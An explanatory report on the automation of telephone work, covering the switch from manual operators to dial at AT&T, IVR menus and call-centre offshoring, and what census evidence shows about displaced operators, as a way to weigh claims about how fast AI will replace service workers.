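# What earlier customer service automation suggests about how fast AI will displace workers

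## Three earlier changes in telephone service and the claims about AI they test

Customer service automation is the use of machines to do work that a company's employees once did for its customers. From the 1890s automatic telephone exchanges began to replace the operators who connected calls by hand, and from the 1970s phone menus took over simple requests such as checking a bank balance. From the 1990s companies also moved call centres to countries with lower wages, which mainly relocated the work rather than automating it. All three changes reduced the human work in telephone service in richer countries, and people who disagree about how fast AI will replace service workers now cite them as precedents.

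Writers draw opposite lessons from the automation of telephone switchboards. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, stressed that the women at the switchboards kept their jobs for decades after the machine that could replace them arrived. A 2024 post on the blog Conversable Economist, *Telephone Operators the Elimination of a Job*, notes that people often tell the same story as reassurance that workers who lose their jobs find others. Yet the economists Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, judged that local operators lost their work more abruptly than workers in most at-risk occupations today are likely to. Both accounts of the pace can be right, because the national changeover took most of a century, but the cutover from operators to dial service in a single exchange or city could happen overnight. Feigenbaum and Gross also put the share of working women exposed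 to the change close to the share of American workers who are now cashiers or customer service staff.

### What operators, phone menus and call centres do

In 1910, a caller could seldom reach another telephone directly. Every telephone in a district had a wire to a central exchange, where an operator answered, asked whom the caller wanted and plugged a cord into that person's socket on the switchboard (Daugherty 2021, *The Rise and Fall of Telephone Operators*). Connecting a caller's line to the line of the person called is known as call switching.

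In a big city, one call needed several people. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), a study of AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, describes how operators divided the work. An "A" operator watched for the light of a waiting caller, took the request and usually passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the destination and completed the connection. At peak times an "A" operator might connect 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000. Switching was the main part of the job, but operators always did other work too. The "A" operator also timed the call and wrote the ticket for the bill, while colleagues looked up numbers or sorted out calls that had gone wrong. In the early decades, according to Price, operators also took messages, gave the time and the weather, and summoned the police.

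Dial service shifted the work of switching to the caller and to equipment at the exchange. Each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses, which moved a series of selectors until the circuit was complete. Milton Mueller, a communications scholar whom Price interviewed, pointed out that the customer was now doing some of the work.

Interactive voice response (IVR), or the phone menu, is an automated system that takes keypresses or spoken words and routes or completes the call. *Telephone Call Centers*, a 2003 review by Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum, describes an airline whose callers press 1 for flight information and may finish without speaking to anyone. It reports that at many banking call centres of that time, customers served themselves in this way on roughly 80 per cent of calls. The industry calls the share of calls that end in the automated system without being passed to a person the containment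 rate. This rate can overstate how many callers were served, because it can include those who gave up and hung up inside the menu.

*Speech-Enabled Interactive Voice Response Systems*, an International Engineering Consortium tutorial from around 1999, describes phone menus that range from simple to sophisticated. The simplest speech systems only let the caller say "one" instead of pressing it. Directed dialogue offers a choice between named options, such as account information or rates. A natural-language system asks an open question and can act on a whole sentence, such as a request to transfer $500 from one account to another. All of them convey information more slowly than text does. According to *Interactive Voice Response* (2008), a textbook chapter from MIT OpenCourseWare, people speak at 175 to 225 words a minute but easily read 350 to 500. A spoken menu also has to list its options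 one by one, and a caller who misses one must hear the message again.

The menu answers calls for a call centre, an office whose staff, usually called agents, serve customers by telephone. Gans and colleagues describe the path of a call. The telephone network delivers it to the company's own switch, which usually connects it first to the IVR. If the caller wants a person, an automatic call distributor looks for a free agent with the right skills, such as Spanish. If none is free, the caller waits in a queue. Managers put much of their effort into deciding how many agents to have on the phones at each hour, because capacity, above all staff, accounts for 60 to 70 per cent of operating costs. For the same reason, they place a high value on calls that a machine can finish.

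*The Global Call Centre Report* (Holman, Batt and Holtgrewe, 2007) surveyed almost 2,500 centres in 17 countries. The typical centre had 49 workers and handled calls lasting three to four minutes. Subcontractors ran a third of the centres. Of all the centres, 86 per cent served customers in their own country or region, so most call-centre work had not gone abroad.

Offshoring means moving work to another country, whether inside the firm or to a contractor. It differs from outsourcing, which means handing work to another company, possibly in the same town. Published figures sometimes mix the two. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, found no commonly accepted definition of offshoring and warned that the term covered several kinds of trade and investment. Call centres began moving within the United States before they moved abroad. *Lift and Shift* (Dossani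 and Kenney, 2003) describes American firms relocating back offices to small Midwestern towns, where they saved perhaps 20 to 30 per cent but soon ran short of workers. Cheaper data transmission and scripted procedures then made India a practical next step.

### When the changes came

Most of the dates below come from the histories already named. Some of the dates for phone menus come from a popular account, Smith (2016) in *Recorded For Quality Assurance*, and are less certain.

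| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1878 | The first US telephone exchange opens in New Haven, Connecticut | Daugherty |
| 1889 | Almon Strowger, an undertaker, invents mechanical switching | Feigenbaum and Gross |
| 1892 | The first automatic exchange opens in La Porte, Indiana | Price |
| 1919 | An AT&T subsidiary installs the company's first dial telephones | Feigenbaum and Gross |
| 1930s | Dial service passes half of AT&T's network | Feigenbaum and Gross |
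| 1963 | AT&T introduces touch-tone dialling, which later lets callers answer menus | Smith |
| 1970s | Banks begin to use IVR for checking balances | Smith |
| 1978 | Santa Catalina Island, California, completes AT&T's change to dial | Feigenbaum and Gross |
| 1980s | Caribbean offices process airline tickets and credit card records for multinationals | Dossani and Kenney |
| 1990s | Ireland becomes a base for call centres serving Europe | Dossani and Kenney |
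| Late 1990s | A few multinationals try moving customer care to India and the Philippines | Dossani and Kenney |
| March 2003 | Offshored business services employ 171,500 people in India, up from 106,500 a year earlier | Dossani and Kenney |

Price dates the first fully automated office in AT&T's system to December 1921. This is consistent with the 1919 entry, since a company can install dial telephones before it has an office that runs without operators.

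### How long is an adoption lag?

An adoption lag is the time between two stages of a technology's spread, and its length depends heavily on which two. Mechanical switching entered commercial use three years after it was invented, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 30 years after the invention. AT&T then needed between 11 and 21 years to bring dial service to half its network and nearly 60 to finish, 89 years after the invention. A writer can therefore use accurate figures to make automation look fast or slow by choosing which stages to measure.

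Comin and Mestieri, in *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption*, separate when a country takes up a technology from how many units it goes on to use. A working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, *How do new technologies diffuse*, finds that adoption lags fell from 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000. This is evidence that countries are taking up technologies sooner, but a country may take up a technology long before most of its firms have reorganised their work around it.

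### Tasks, jobs, vacancies and people

Arguments about automation often slide between four different events.

A job can survive after a machine takes over some of its tasks, so a containment rate alone doesn't show how many people a company employs. The banks whose menus handled 80 per cent of calls still employed agents for the rest. Gans and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.55 million call-centre agents in the United States in 1999, a number then growing by more than 8 per cent a year.

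When a firm cuts a job, the worker who held it may move to another job there, as some operators did, or may have to leave.

Employers can shrink a workforce through attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. This makes no headlines because it harms nobody on the payroll. It suits call centres because their turnover is high. The typical centre in Holman and colleagues' survey lost 20 per cent of its staff a year. A centre that stopped hiring would shrink to about half its size in three years at that rate, with few or no layoffs, though departures would probably slow once the newest recruits had gone. Something similar happens when a company expands abroad but keeps its workforce at home the same size, which GAO's *Offshoring of Services* (2005) calls "foregone job creation".

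The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people aged 20 and over as displaced if they lost or left a job because the workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished their position or shift. Of the long-tenured workers (three years or more in the job) displaced between 2023 and 2025, 66.1 per cent had work again in January 2026. The bureau's summary, *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026), also reports that 17.0 per cent of the men and 14.3 per cent of the women had left the labour force, which means they are not included in unemployment figures.

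The official definition also leaves out young people who would have had the job but never got the chance to apply. Displacement in the broader sense is the loss of a job, or of an opening that would have existed, because a machine or a distant worker does the task.

### Four claims and their opposites

The case for expecting slow and bearable change from AI rests on four claims. Each could turn out to be false, and people who expect fast displacement argue the opposite of each.

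1. *Service automation takes decades.* The stages that matter are a machine's first commercial use and the point at which most of the human work has gone. On the opposing view, AI can run on the telephone lines and computers that call centres already have, so a few years may be enough. One large service occupation emptied within a few years of AI's first use there would refute the claim as a general rule.

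2. *Poor quality forces firms to bring people back.* Here the mechanism is quality backlash, meaning customer resistance that shows in complaints, avoidance, lost business or new rules. The opposing claim is that customers grumble and adapt, or that the machine improves before their anger costs the firm much. Complaints alone cannot decide between the two, because the claim concerns rehiring. Nor does every return of work restore the old job. A firm that closes an office in Manila and opens one in a cheap town at home has reshored the work, but the agents it first dismissed may live a thousand miles away.

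3. *Displaced workers find comparable work.* "Comparable" has to mean similar pay and standing, or the claim becomes too easy to satisfy; the 66.1 per cent above includes anyone who took a worse job. Those who expect fast displacement reply that incumbent workers, the people already in the job when the machine arrives, fall into lower-paid work or drop out altogether.

4. *Total employment holds up.* The reasoning is that automation frees labour for which employers find other uses, a process economists call reinstatement. About offshoring, GAO reported in 2005 that many economists expected no effect on total US employment in the long run, while accepting that some workers would lose their jobs in the short run. Agreement was not complete. The Congressional Research Service (2005) recorded that some observers blamed offshoring for a "jobless recovery" after the 2001 recession, and that others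 thought the link between growth and job creation was intact. The opposing claim about automation is stronger. In a policy brief, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, describe the fear as one of a sweeping and permanent fall in the demand for labour.

Total employment can hold up while displaced workers do badly, since the new jobs may go to younger people. So a healthy national employment rate does not prove that the operators were all right.

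### What the evidence can settle

- Company archives reveal why managers waited and what changed their minds, but only in that company, and AT&T was a regulated monopoly.
- Census records can follow the same person from one decade to the next, though a woman who spent two years out of work in between may leave no trace of it.
- Job counts track the size of an occupation without explaining it, and they depend on who is in the count: for 1930 Daugherty gives 235,000 female operators in the country, while Feigenbaum and Gross give nearly 190,000 operators of both sexes in the telephone industry alone.
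- An announced job cut dates a firm's intention and gives its stated reason, and either may differ from what then happens.
- Field studies inside a workplace can measure what a tool does to speed and quality there, but not what happens to employment once every competitor has the tool.
- Surveys record what customers and managers think of a service, which is a weak guide to whether they will leave it or rehire for it.
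- Economic theory identifies the forces that could replace lost work and the conditions they need; it cannot supply their size or their timing.
- Forecasts document what informed people expected, and cannot establish the pace of anything.

Forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of change in telephone work. Congressional hearings in 1940 raised the prospect of a completely mechanised telephone service within "a few years", but AT&T took another 38 years to achieve it. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker thought the relative decline of operators might be nearly over. By Price's figures, their number fell from a little under 250,000 in 1960 to 40,000 in 1984. During the offshoring debate, the Public Policy Institute of California observed that nobody had yet reliably measured how often business-service jobs moved abroad, and called the figures in circulation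 "highly speculative".

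## What company records show about the slow switch to dial telephones

American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) kept its engineers' memoranda, cost comparisons and internal histories, which help explain why the company took so long to replace its local operators. Feigenbaum and Gross published the main study of these documents in *Management Science* in December 2024, three years after the working paper appeared. They combined the documents with census records and, with research assistants, reviewed more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find out when each city switched to dial.

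AT&T seemed well placed to automate quickly. It controlled the regional telephone companies, known together as the Bell System, and owned Western Electric, which made their equipment. It had plenty of capital and could tailor the machines to its own needs. It also had a strong motive. By the 1920s, according to a 2023 presentation by Feigenbaum and Gross, the company was connecting more than 60 million calls a day by hand, and operators made up over half its workforce.

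### Thirty years from the invention to the first Bell dial telephone

AT&T's competitors were the first to use the switch that Almon Strowger invented in 1889. Thousands of independent telephone companies entered the business after the original Bell patents expired in 1894, and a handful of them bought Strowger's system. They used it especially in small rural exchanges, where it was hard to keep an operator on duty day and night.

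AT&T's own early trials went badly. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2022), an earlier draft of the same study, describes two. A few dozen Bell exchanges bought a 100-line automatic system in the early 1900s, and experience with it persuaded the company that the technology was not ready. Engineers developed a 10,000-line system in 1903, but it saved little money and gave no better service than operators did. A year later, AT&T's chief engineer called the future of automatic exchanges in the Bell companies "more or less uncertain".

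Independent telephone companies were already running Strowger automatic exchanges in Chicago, Dayton and Grand Rapids when AT&T studied them there in 1904. The machines worked, but AT&T doubted that they worked better than a good manual switchboard. By 1905, according to the company's internal history, operators gave fast and accurate service in exchanges of almost every size. AT&T also worried about "putting a complicated system under the control of the subscriber", with no skilled operator to supervise.

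That internal history dates from 1937, long after the decisions it explains, and its author was writing for the company and had little reason to discuss managers' timidity. A government account from the period partly supports it. The US Bureau of Standards' *Telephone Service* (1921) says automatic switching was practical for small communities from the start but needed many years of development before it suited a large city. It also says the system became a real competitor to hand switching some time after a redesign in about 1905. Technical shortcomings therefore explain much of AT&T's delay before that date and less of it afterwards.

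AT&T continued testing and ran a field trial in Newark in 1913. In 1917 it began advising its regional companies to install mechanical switching for local calls in large cities with several exchanges. Its engineers expected this to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 per cent. The first Bell dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919.

According to company papers, AT&T changed its mind because hand switching was becoming too complex in big cities, operators' wages were rising, and suitable recruits were running short. A 1930 memorandum warned that the company would need most of the young women in its recruiting pool within a few years. AT&T had made that pool small by generally hiring only young, white, American-born women and expecting a pleasing voice and an even temper.

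The census data support only part of this explanation. Cities where more young women had jobs did not get dial service sooner, which is evidence against a general labour shortage as the cause. But in smaller cities the share of young women working as operators rose by about a quarter in the decade before the switch to dial, so AT&T's own hiring was straining the supply of workers. The 2022 draft also reports that cities with an operators' union by 1920 were about 10 percentage points more likely to have dial service by 1940, after adjusting for population, but the 2023 revision leaves unions out.

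Dial service then spread quickly for two decades. It reached 32 per cent of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940, although the company planned few new conversions during the Depression. During the Second World War, government limits on copper use almost stopped installation. AT&T finished converting the rest in 1978, ending with Santa Catalina Island, which had about 2,000 inhabitants.

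### Why one task was so hard to remove

Feigenbaum and Gross show that AT&T had built most of its business on the assumption that an operator would answer each call. Replacing operators with machines therefore meant changing many other things as well.

One of them was the telephone number. In a city with several exchanges, a telephone's address consisted of the exchange's name and a four-digit number, and the caller told the operator both. Callers could not send a name with a dial that had only ten numbered holes, so AT&T printed letters beside the digits and had callers dial the first three letters of the exchange. On a dial with ABC at 2, GHI at 4 and MNO at 6, someone calling Main 1234 dialled M, A and I and then the four digits, and the equipment received 624-1234. Customers could therefore go on using exchange names. Feigenbaum and Gross think that dial service might not have been feasible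 without this idea.

Every customer also needed a new directory and a telephone with a dial. Western Electric had to learn to make automatic equipment in large quantities, and some exchanges needed new buildings to house it.

Billing was another difficulty, because operators recorded each charged call on a ticket. They also had to identify the caller and apply the right rate, according to *When Telephone Operators were Accountants*, a paper for the Business History Conference. Many companies charged a flat fee for local service, so billing was a greater obstacle for calls between towns. AT&T automated local calls first, and operators continued to run the long-distance switchboards until after 1940.

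Exchanges also had to find new ways to handle enquiries about numbers, faulty connections and emergencies. Because a city changed over in stages, customers with dials had to be able to reach people whose exchanges still used operators. The Bureau of Standards describes separate equipment for calls from automatic to manual exchanges and for calls in the opposite direction.

AT&T also needed new cost accounting, because wages are a running cost and switching machines are a capital investment. It had to get regulators' permission to change its prices, and newspaper reports of the jobs lost at each cutover made its plans publicly controversial.

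Finally, customers had to learn to dial. Telephone companies taught them through newspapers, radio, short films at the cinema and in-person demonstrations. Some customers resisted. In 1924, the banker J. P. Morgan refused to dial, and the New York Telephone Company laid a special line to his office so that he could keep manual service. In 1930, the US Senate passed a resolution demanding its old telephones back after dial telephones unexpectedly appeared in senators' offices. Both stories come from newspaper reports that Feigenbaum and Gross cite in their 2022 draft. They are evidence that some powerful customers were irritated, but not that resistance delayed dial service for anyone else.

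Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay mainly to the links between switching and the rest of the company. They reject the simpler explanation that AT&T could not separate switching from the timing and billing that the same operator did, because AT&T gave the remaining duties to other workers when it automated. The numbering problem fits their view well, since it had nothing to do with how AT&T divided up an operator's work.

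They could measure one part of this reorganisation, staffing, across the country. Using the censuses from 1910 to 1940, they compared 2,846 cities of up to 100,000 people before and after cutovers, with cities that still had manual service as the comparison group. Telephone companies in the converted cities lost many operators but employed roughly 10 per cent more female clerks, 9 per cent more managers and 14 per cent more electrical engineers. The number of electricians fell by about 10 per cent. These changes suggest that the companies reorganised the work around the new machines. However, the numbers of workers in these other jobs were small to begin with, and the changes cannot be used to work out how many years any particular obstacle added to the switch.

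#### When automating one task makes a company worse off

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why a company might wait. They imagine a business with several activities, such as billing and directory assistance. Each activity involves its own task and also depends on one shared task, which they call the integral task. At AT&T, the integral task was call switching.

The company can do each task by hand or by machine. In any one activity, automating either its own task or the shared task lowers the cost by α/2. Using the same method for both brings a further saving of β, because the two then fit together. The cost of an activity is therefore:

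cost = 1 − (α/2 × number of the two tasks automated) − (β, if both use the same method)

Suppose that α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. The activity costs 0.85 when people do everything. If the company automates only the switching, the cost rises to 0.90, because the machine saves 0.10 but the mismatch adds 0.15. If the company automates both tasks, the cost falls to 0.65. In general, automating the shared task alone never saves money when β is greater than α/2, even if the machine is free. Automating everything may save money, but the company has to buy a machine for every task. It may do better to wait until the machines become cheaper or more effective, and then automate many tasks at once.

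The numbers in this example are illustrative, and Feigenbaum and Gross do not estimate β for AT&T, so the model gives a reason for delay but cannot be used to predict its length. The choice was also less stark than the model implies. AT&T ran automatic local switching alongside manual long-distance and information services for decades, so a mixture must have been workable once engineers had learned to connect the two.

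Some automation avoids this kind of obstacle. Households could replace hand laundering with a washing machine without reorganising anything else, and farmers took up hybrid seed corn quickly because it required no dramatic changes to their farming. The US Internal Revenue Service had a harder time when it began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s. It needed a new system for identifying taxpayers, and it moved work from local branches to central offices. Feigenbaum and Gross chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show which kind of automation is more common. They believe many uses of AI resemble the switchboard, but that claim needs evidence about AI itself.

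#### Years of planning for a few minutes' work

With experience, AT&T made the switch to dial routine. Regional company managers decided when to convert each exchange, and preparation took two to three years. They set the date in advance, usually for midnight on a Saturday, when few people made calls. Technicians then cut the wires to the manual switchboard and connected them to the automatic equipment in only a few minutes.

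A small city normally switched to dial all at once, but New York had hundreds of exchanges, and the telephone company converted them neighbourhood by neighbourhood over many years.

### Why small towns waited longest

Although AT&T had a tested routine, it still needed nearly 60 years to finish switching to dial. The order in which cities switched may help explain why. The table gives averages from Feigenbaum and Gross for cities with more than 2,000 inhabitants in 1920. It excludes New York and 29 cities that had a cutover before 1920. Independent companies served most of those 29.

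| First cutover | Number of cities | Average population aged 16 and over in 1910 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1921–1925 | 62 | 116,820 |
| 1926–1930 | 114 | 43,870 |
| 1931–1935 | 67 | 18,410 |
| 1936–1940 | 60 | 9,140 |
| None found by April 1940 | 2,660 | 4,060 |

By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 per cent of cities ranked 51 to 100, 31 per cent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 per cent of the rest. These figures probably exaggerate the gap between large and small cities a little. A large city counts as soon as one of its exchanges switches to dial, while the search may have missed switches in small towns whose newspapers are not online. But such errors are unlikely to explain a difference between 98 and 7 per cent.

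Part of the explanation is ordinary economies of scale. A company that pays a fixed cost to install a machine recovers it sooner where the machine handles more work. Feigenbaum and Gross add a stronger effect, which comes from the number of pairs of people who might want to talk. With Q subscribers, the number of possible connections is:

Q(Q − 1) / 2

A town with 2,000 subscribers has just under 2 million possible connections between them. A city with 50,000 has 25 times as many subscribers but about 625 times as many possible connections, or about 1.25 billion.

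The model assumes that the cost of switching by hand depends on possible connections. Let c be the cost of serving each one by hand and c′ the lower cost by machine. Automation then saves about:

(c − c′) × Q² / 2

On this assumption, a city of 50,000 subscribers saves about 625 times as much as a town of 2,000. If installation cost the same in both places, the price would have to fall to 1/625 of its original level before the town saved as much per dollar as the city did at the original price. Feigenbaum and Gross also assume that the machines improve more slowly over time, which makes the town's wait longer. Since 43.5 per cent of Americans lived in rural areas in 1940, a great many exchanges were in the small town's position.

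### Do an operator's costs depend on possible connections?

The weakness of this model is that operators' workload depends on how many calls people actually make, not how many connections are possible. A subscriber who could reach 50,000 people instead of 2,000 doesn't make 25 times as many calls.

Telephone companies planned their staffing by measuring operators' work. The Bureau of Standards describes how operators recorded each call with counters or tally slips, and managers converted the totals into "work units". One unit was the labour of connecting a simple local call on a standard switchboard. An operator of average skill, working in a team of five or more, could handle 230 such calls an hour. Large teams had an advantage because a free operator could help a busy neighbour.

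National figures also fit the model poorly. Between 1902 and 1917 the number of telephones in the United States grew almost fivefold, according to census data reproduced by Feigenbaum and Gross. Calls per telephone fell from about 2,140 a year to 1,860, and the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. If labour costs had grown with the square of the number of subscribers, employees per call should have risen sharply. The comparison is rough, because many of the new telephones were in new places and switchboards improved over the period, but AT&T had not yet installed any dial telephones.

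Large cities did have some extra costs. A call between two exchanges usually needed two operators, and sometimes three, while a call in a small town needed one. City operators also had more routes to learn, and the Bureau reports that in some large cities they stayed only about a year on average, so companies were constantly training replacements. But going from one operator per call to two or three is a much smaller increase than the model implies.

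The number of switchboard sockets may have grown with the square of the number of subscribers, even if the number of operators did not. On a large board, each operator had to be able to reach a socket for every line. Doubling the number of subscribers roughly doubled both the lines and the operators, so it could quadruple the number of sockets. Eventually the board became too large for anyone to reach across, and the company had to divide the work between exchanges.

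A more cautious version of the model lets costs grow faster than the number of subscribers but more slowly than its square. Feigenbaum and Gross allow for this by writing the cost of switching as cQ^φ, where φ can take different values. The choice makes a large difference to the comparison between 50,000 subscribers and 2,000:

| Value of φ | Saving in the city compared with the town |
|---:|---:|
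| 1.0 | 25 times |
| 1.2 | 48 times |
| 1.5 | 125 times |
| 2.0 | 625 times |

With a fixed installation cost, large cities should automate first at every value in the table. So the order of adoption supports the general argument about scale, but it can't confirm the figure of 625.

The Bureau notes that an automatic exchange needed more switches when it carried more calls, so installation was not really a fixed cost either. The model also leaves out the cost of paying someone at a village exchange to wait through the night for a few calls, which is why some rural independents bought automatic equipment long before AT&T did.

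### Was AT&T slow because it was a monopoly?

A 1913 settlement with the US Department of Justice effectively made AT&T a regulated monopoly. Regulators limited the return it could earn on its capital, so much of any saving in wages might have gone to customers. AT&T also had few competitors that could take its customers if it fell behind. A company in a competitive market might have switched to dial much faster.

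Feigenbaum and Gross reply that this form of regulation encouraged investment in machines. AT&T could use the cost of new equipment to justify higher rates, and newspapers often reported a rate increase alongside a cutover. State regulators set local rates and federal regulators set interstate rates, but both services used the same equipment, so AT&T had some freedom to choose how to divide the cost between them. According to Milton Mueller, AT&T shifted costs to local service, which the stricter state regulators oversaw, to justify higher local rates.

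AT&T also had an incentive to adopt dial telephones so that it could grow. If regulators fixed its profit margin, it could earn more only by serving more customers, and overloaded switchboards limited how many it could serve. The 2022 draft by Feigenbaum and Gross offers some support for this explanation. In cities of 50,000 to 100,000 people, the number of home telephones had not been growing unusually fast before the switch to dial but grew strongly afterwards. The estimates imply that over ten years the number rose by more than 50 per cent of its 1919 level.

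Monopoly is also a poor explanation for the early part of the delay. AT&T rejected automatic switching when it faced the most competition. Its share of American telephones fell from 56 per cent in 1902 to 51 per cent in 1907, and some of its competitors were already using automatic switches.

Other countries took at least as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, 64 years later. Australia took 79 years, from 1912 to 1991. AT&T's conversion, from Norfolk to Santa Catalina, took 59 years. State-owned postal services ran the British and Australian networks, so the American system of regulating profits cannot be the only cause of slow automation. The comparison is limited because the end dates depend on the last small exchange in each country. Feigenbaum and Gross do not report when Britain or Australia passed the halfway point, which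 AT&T reached in the 1930s.

State-owned networks are not evidence of how competition would have affected automation, and Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that they have no direct comparison. They suspect that competition would have slowed it, because companies sharing a city would each have had fewer customers to spread the cost across. They cite research finding that cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns. The independents' experience suggests the opposite. Though mostly smaller than AT&T, they put automatic exchanges into service years earlier, which gave AT&T working examples to study and, in some cases, buy.

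## What census data show about displaced operators and the women who came after them

AT&T's records cover when and why the company replaced its operators but contain little about what became of the women, so Feigenbaum and Gross turned to the census. Their 2024 study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, separates incumbent operators from young women who reached working age after most of the jobs had gone. The young women found other work about as often as before. The incumbents did worse, and those over 25 were the most likely to stop working.

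Switchboard operators were mostly young, white, American-born women. In 1920 the job employed about 4 per cent of the nearly three million such women who had jobs, and it was the fifth most common occupation for those aged 16 to 20. AT&T did not hire Black operators until after 1940. The study of newcomers therefore concentrates on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, called "young women" below.

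### Why it helps that cities changed over in different years

Between 1910 and 1940, girls stayed at school longer, offices hired many more women, and the Depression destroyed jobs of every kind. The share of white, American-born women aged 16 to 20 who were in work fell from 42.5 to 28.3 per cent. A simple comparison of the two years would therefore include changes that dial telephones did not cause.

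Feigenbaum and Gross deal with this by comparing 2,845 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920. Of these, 261 had a cutover before the census of April 1940. They leave larger cities, which changed in stages, out of the main analysis. Their estimate of what a cutover did is a difference between two changes:

effect = (change in cities with a cutover) − (change over the same years in similar cities without one)

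Suppose operators make up 4 per cent of working young women in two similar towns in 1920. By 1930 one town has dial service and its share has dropped to 2 per cent, while the other still has manual service and its share has risen to 4.5 per cent. The estimated effect of dial service is a fall of 2.5 points, because without it the first town's share would presumably also have risen by half a point.

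The method requires cities that were alike apart from their telephones. Each regional telephone company chose its own dates for switching to dial, which made such cities easier to find. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, Worcester in June 1930, and Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles from Lawrence, in March 1939. Only Lawrence had dial at the time of the 1930 census. The Depression hit all three cities, so a difference that had appeared between Lawrence and Lowell by then is unlikely to come from the national economy.

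Large cities generally automated first, so the dates were not random. The study therefore lets the effect of population vary by census and age. It also finds that young women's employment had been moving in much the same way in cities about to automate as elsewhere. Adding a forecast of local job growth, based on each city's mix of industries, does not change the results.

When cutover dates are staggered, cities that have already changed may serve as the comparison for cities that change later, and any slow after-effects in the early cities then distort the estimate. This is a minor worry here, since more than 90 per cent of the cities had no cutover by 1940. Three newer methods designed for the problem give consistent answers.

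### How quickly the jobs went

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators in a city fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Nearly all of the fall came by the next observation, within two years, and Feigenbaum and Gross find no recovery afterwards. The loss was abrupt for the operators in any one city, however long the national changeover and the local preparations took.

Consistent with this, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1932) calculated that replacing manual service with dial reduced employment opportunities for operators by about two-thirds. A month later, Science News published a more alarming version, *Dial Telephones Add Almost Seventy Thousand to Jobless* (1932). But fewer opportunities did not necessarily mean that women lost their jobs. The telephone industry employed more operators in 1930 than in 1920, even though about a third of American telephones had dials by then,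 so much of the loss up to that point was jobs that companies would otherwise have added.

At any one time, the jobs that disappeared made up about 2 per cent of young women's employment in a city. Many more women than that held one at some point, because few operators stayed long. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that 13.7 per cent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point between 1910 and 1940. When a town changed to dial, it lost one of the most likely first jobs for girls leaving school.

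### What the next young women did instead

Overall employment among young women barely changed. After a cutover, the share in work rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, from an average of about 40 per cent. Young women were also no more likely to stay at school or marry.

That estimate is uncertain. Its standard error is 0.43 points, so the 95 per cent range runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. The loss of operators' jobs amounted to 0.66 per cent of all young women, and a fall in employment of that size lies inside the range. Feigenbaum and Gross report that they can rule out a fall that large only at a significance level just above 10 per cent, a weaker standard than the 5 per cent economists normally use. Complete absorption is the best guess, but the data would also fit a town in which half of the would-be operators found no other work.

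The study counts a woman as working if she told the census taker that she was in the labour force and named an occupation. This definition may include some women who were looking for a job, particularly in the 1930s.

The next table shows which occupations grew. It gives the percentage-point change, after a cutover, in the share of working young women who held each kind of job.

| Occupation | Ages 16–25 | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
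|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 | −0.21 | −0.31 |

If the would-be operators had spread across other occupations in proportion to each occupation's existing size, secretarial work would have gained about 0.18 points and restaurant work 0.06. The actual increases were much larger.

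Typists and stenographers earned about as much as operators did, and restaurant workers earned less. Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that later cohorts often found jobs of similar quality. That conclusion is fair for women in their early twenties, but among teenagers restaurant work grew by more than twice as much as secretarial work. In an earlier summary of their research, they report that women aged 19 to 22 had jobs that paid about the same after a cutover, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to have lower-paying ones.

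The typical earnings of the occupations held by workers aged 16 to 20 fell by about 1.9 per cent. That is a small average decline, but fewer than 2 in 100 of these workers would have been operators, so if the whole decline came from them, each lost a great deal. The employment rate doesn't measure this loss, because a girl serving lunches in 1935 who would have worked at a switchboard in 1925 still counted as employed.

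### Where the other jobs came from

Feigenbaum and Gross consider six explanations for the stable employment rate. They favour the last, that employers found new uses for young women's labour, mainly because the evidence for the other five is weak.

Lower wages are the most obvious alternative explanation. With fewer jobs at the telephone company, more women would compete for other work, which would lower pay and lead employers to hire more of them. The census first collected wage data in 1940, so the study compares pay in cities that had cut over shortly before then with pay elsewhere, and young women's wages with those of older women and of men. It finds no consistent decline. However, only 72 cutovers happened close enough to 1940 to use, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

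A much smaller fall in wages would have been enough to absorb the 1.5 per cent of working young women who would have been operators. If employers take on 1 per cent more workers for each 1 per cent drop in pay, wages need to fall by only about 1.5 per cent. The test could not detect a fall that small, so lower pay remains a possible explanation.

The would-be operators might instead have pushed other people out of work. If so, young, white, American-born women should have taken a growing share of jobs such as typist or waitress after a cutover, but their share did not grow. This suggests that they did not displace Black women or older workers, who had most to fear from the competition. But it also slightly weakens the favoured explanation. If restaurants expanded because young women had become available, those women's share of restaurant jobs should have risen at least a little. Equal growth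 for everyone would also fit a town whose restaurants were expanding for other reasons, despite the study's adjustments for local growth.

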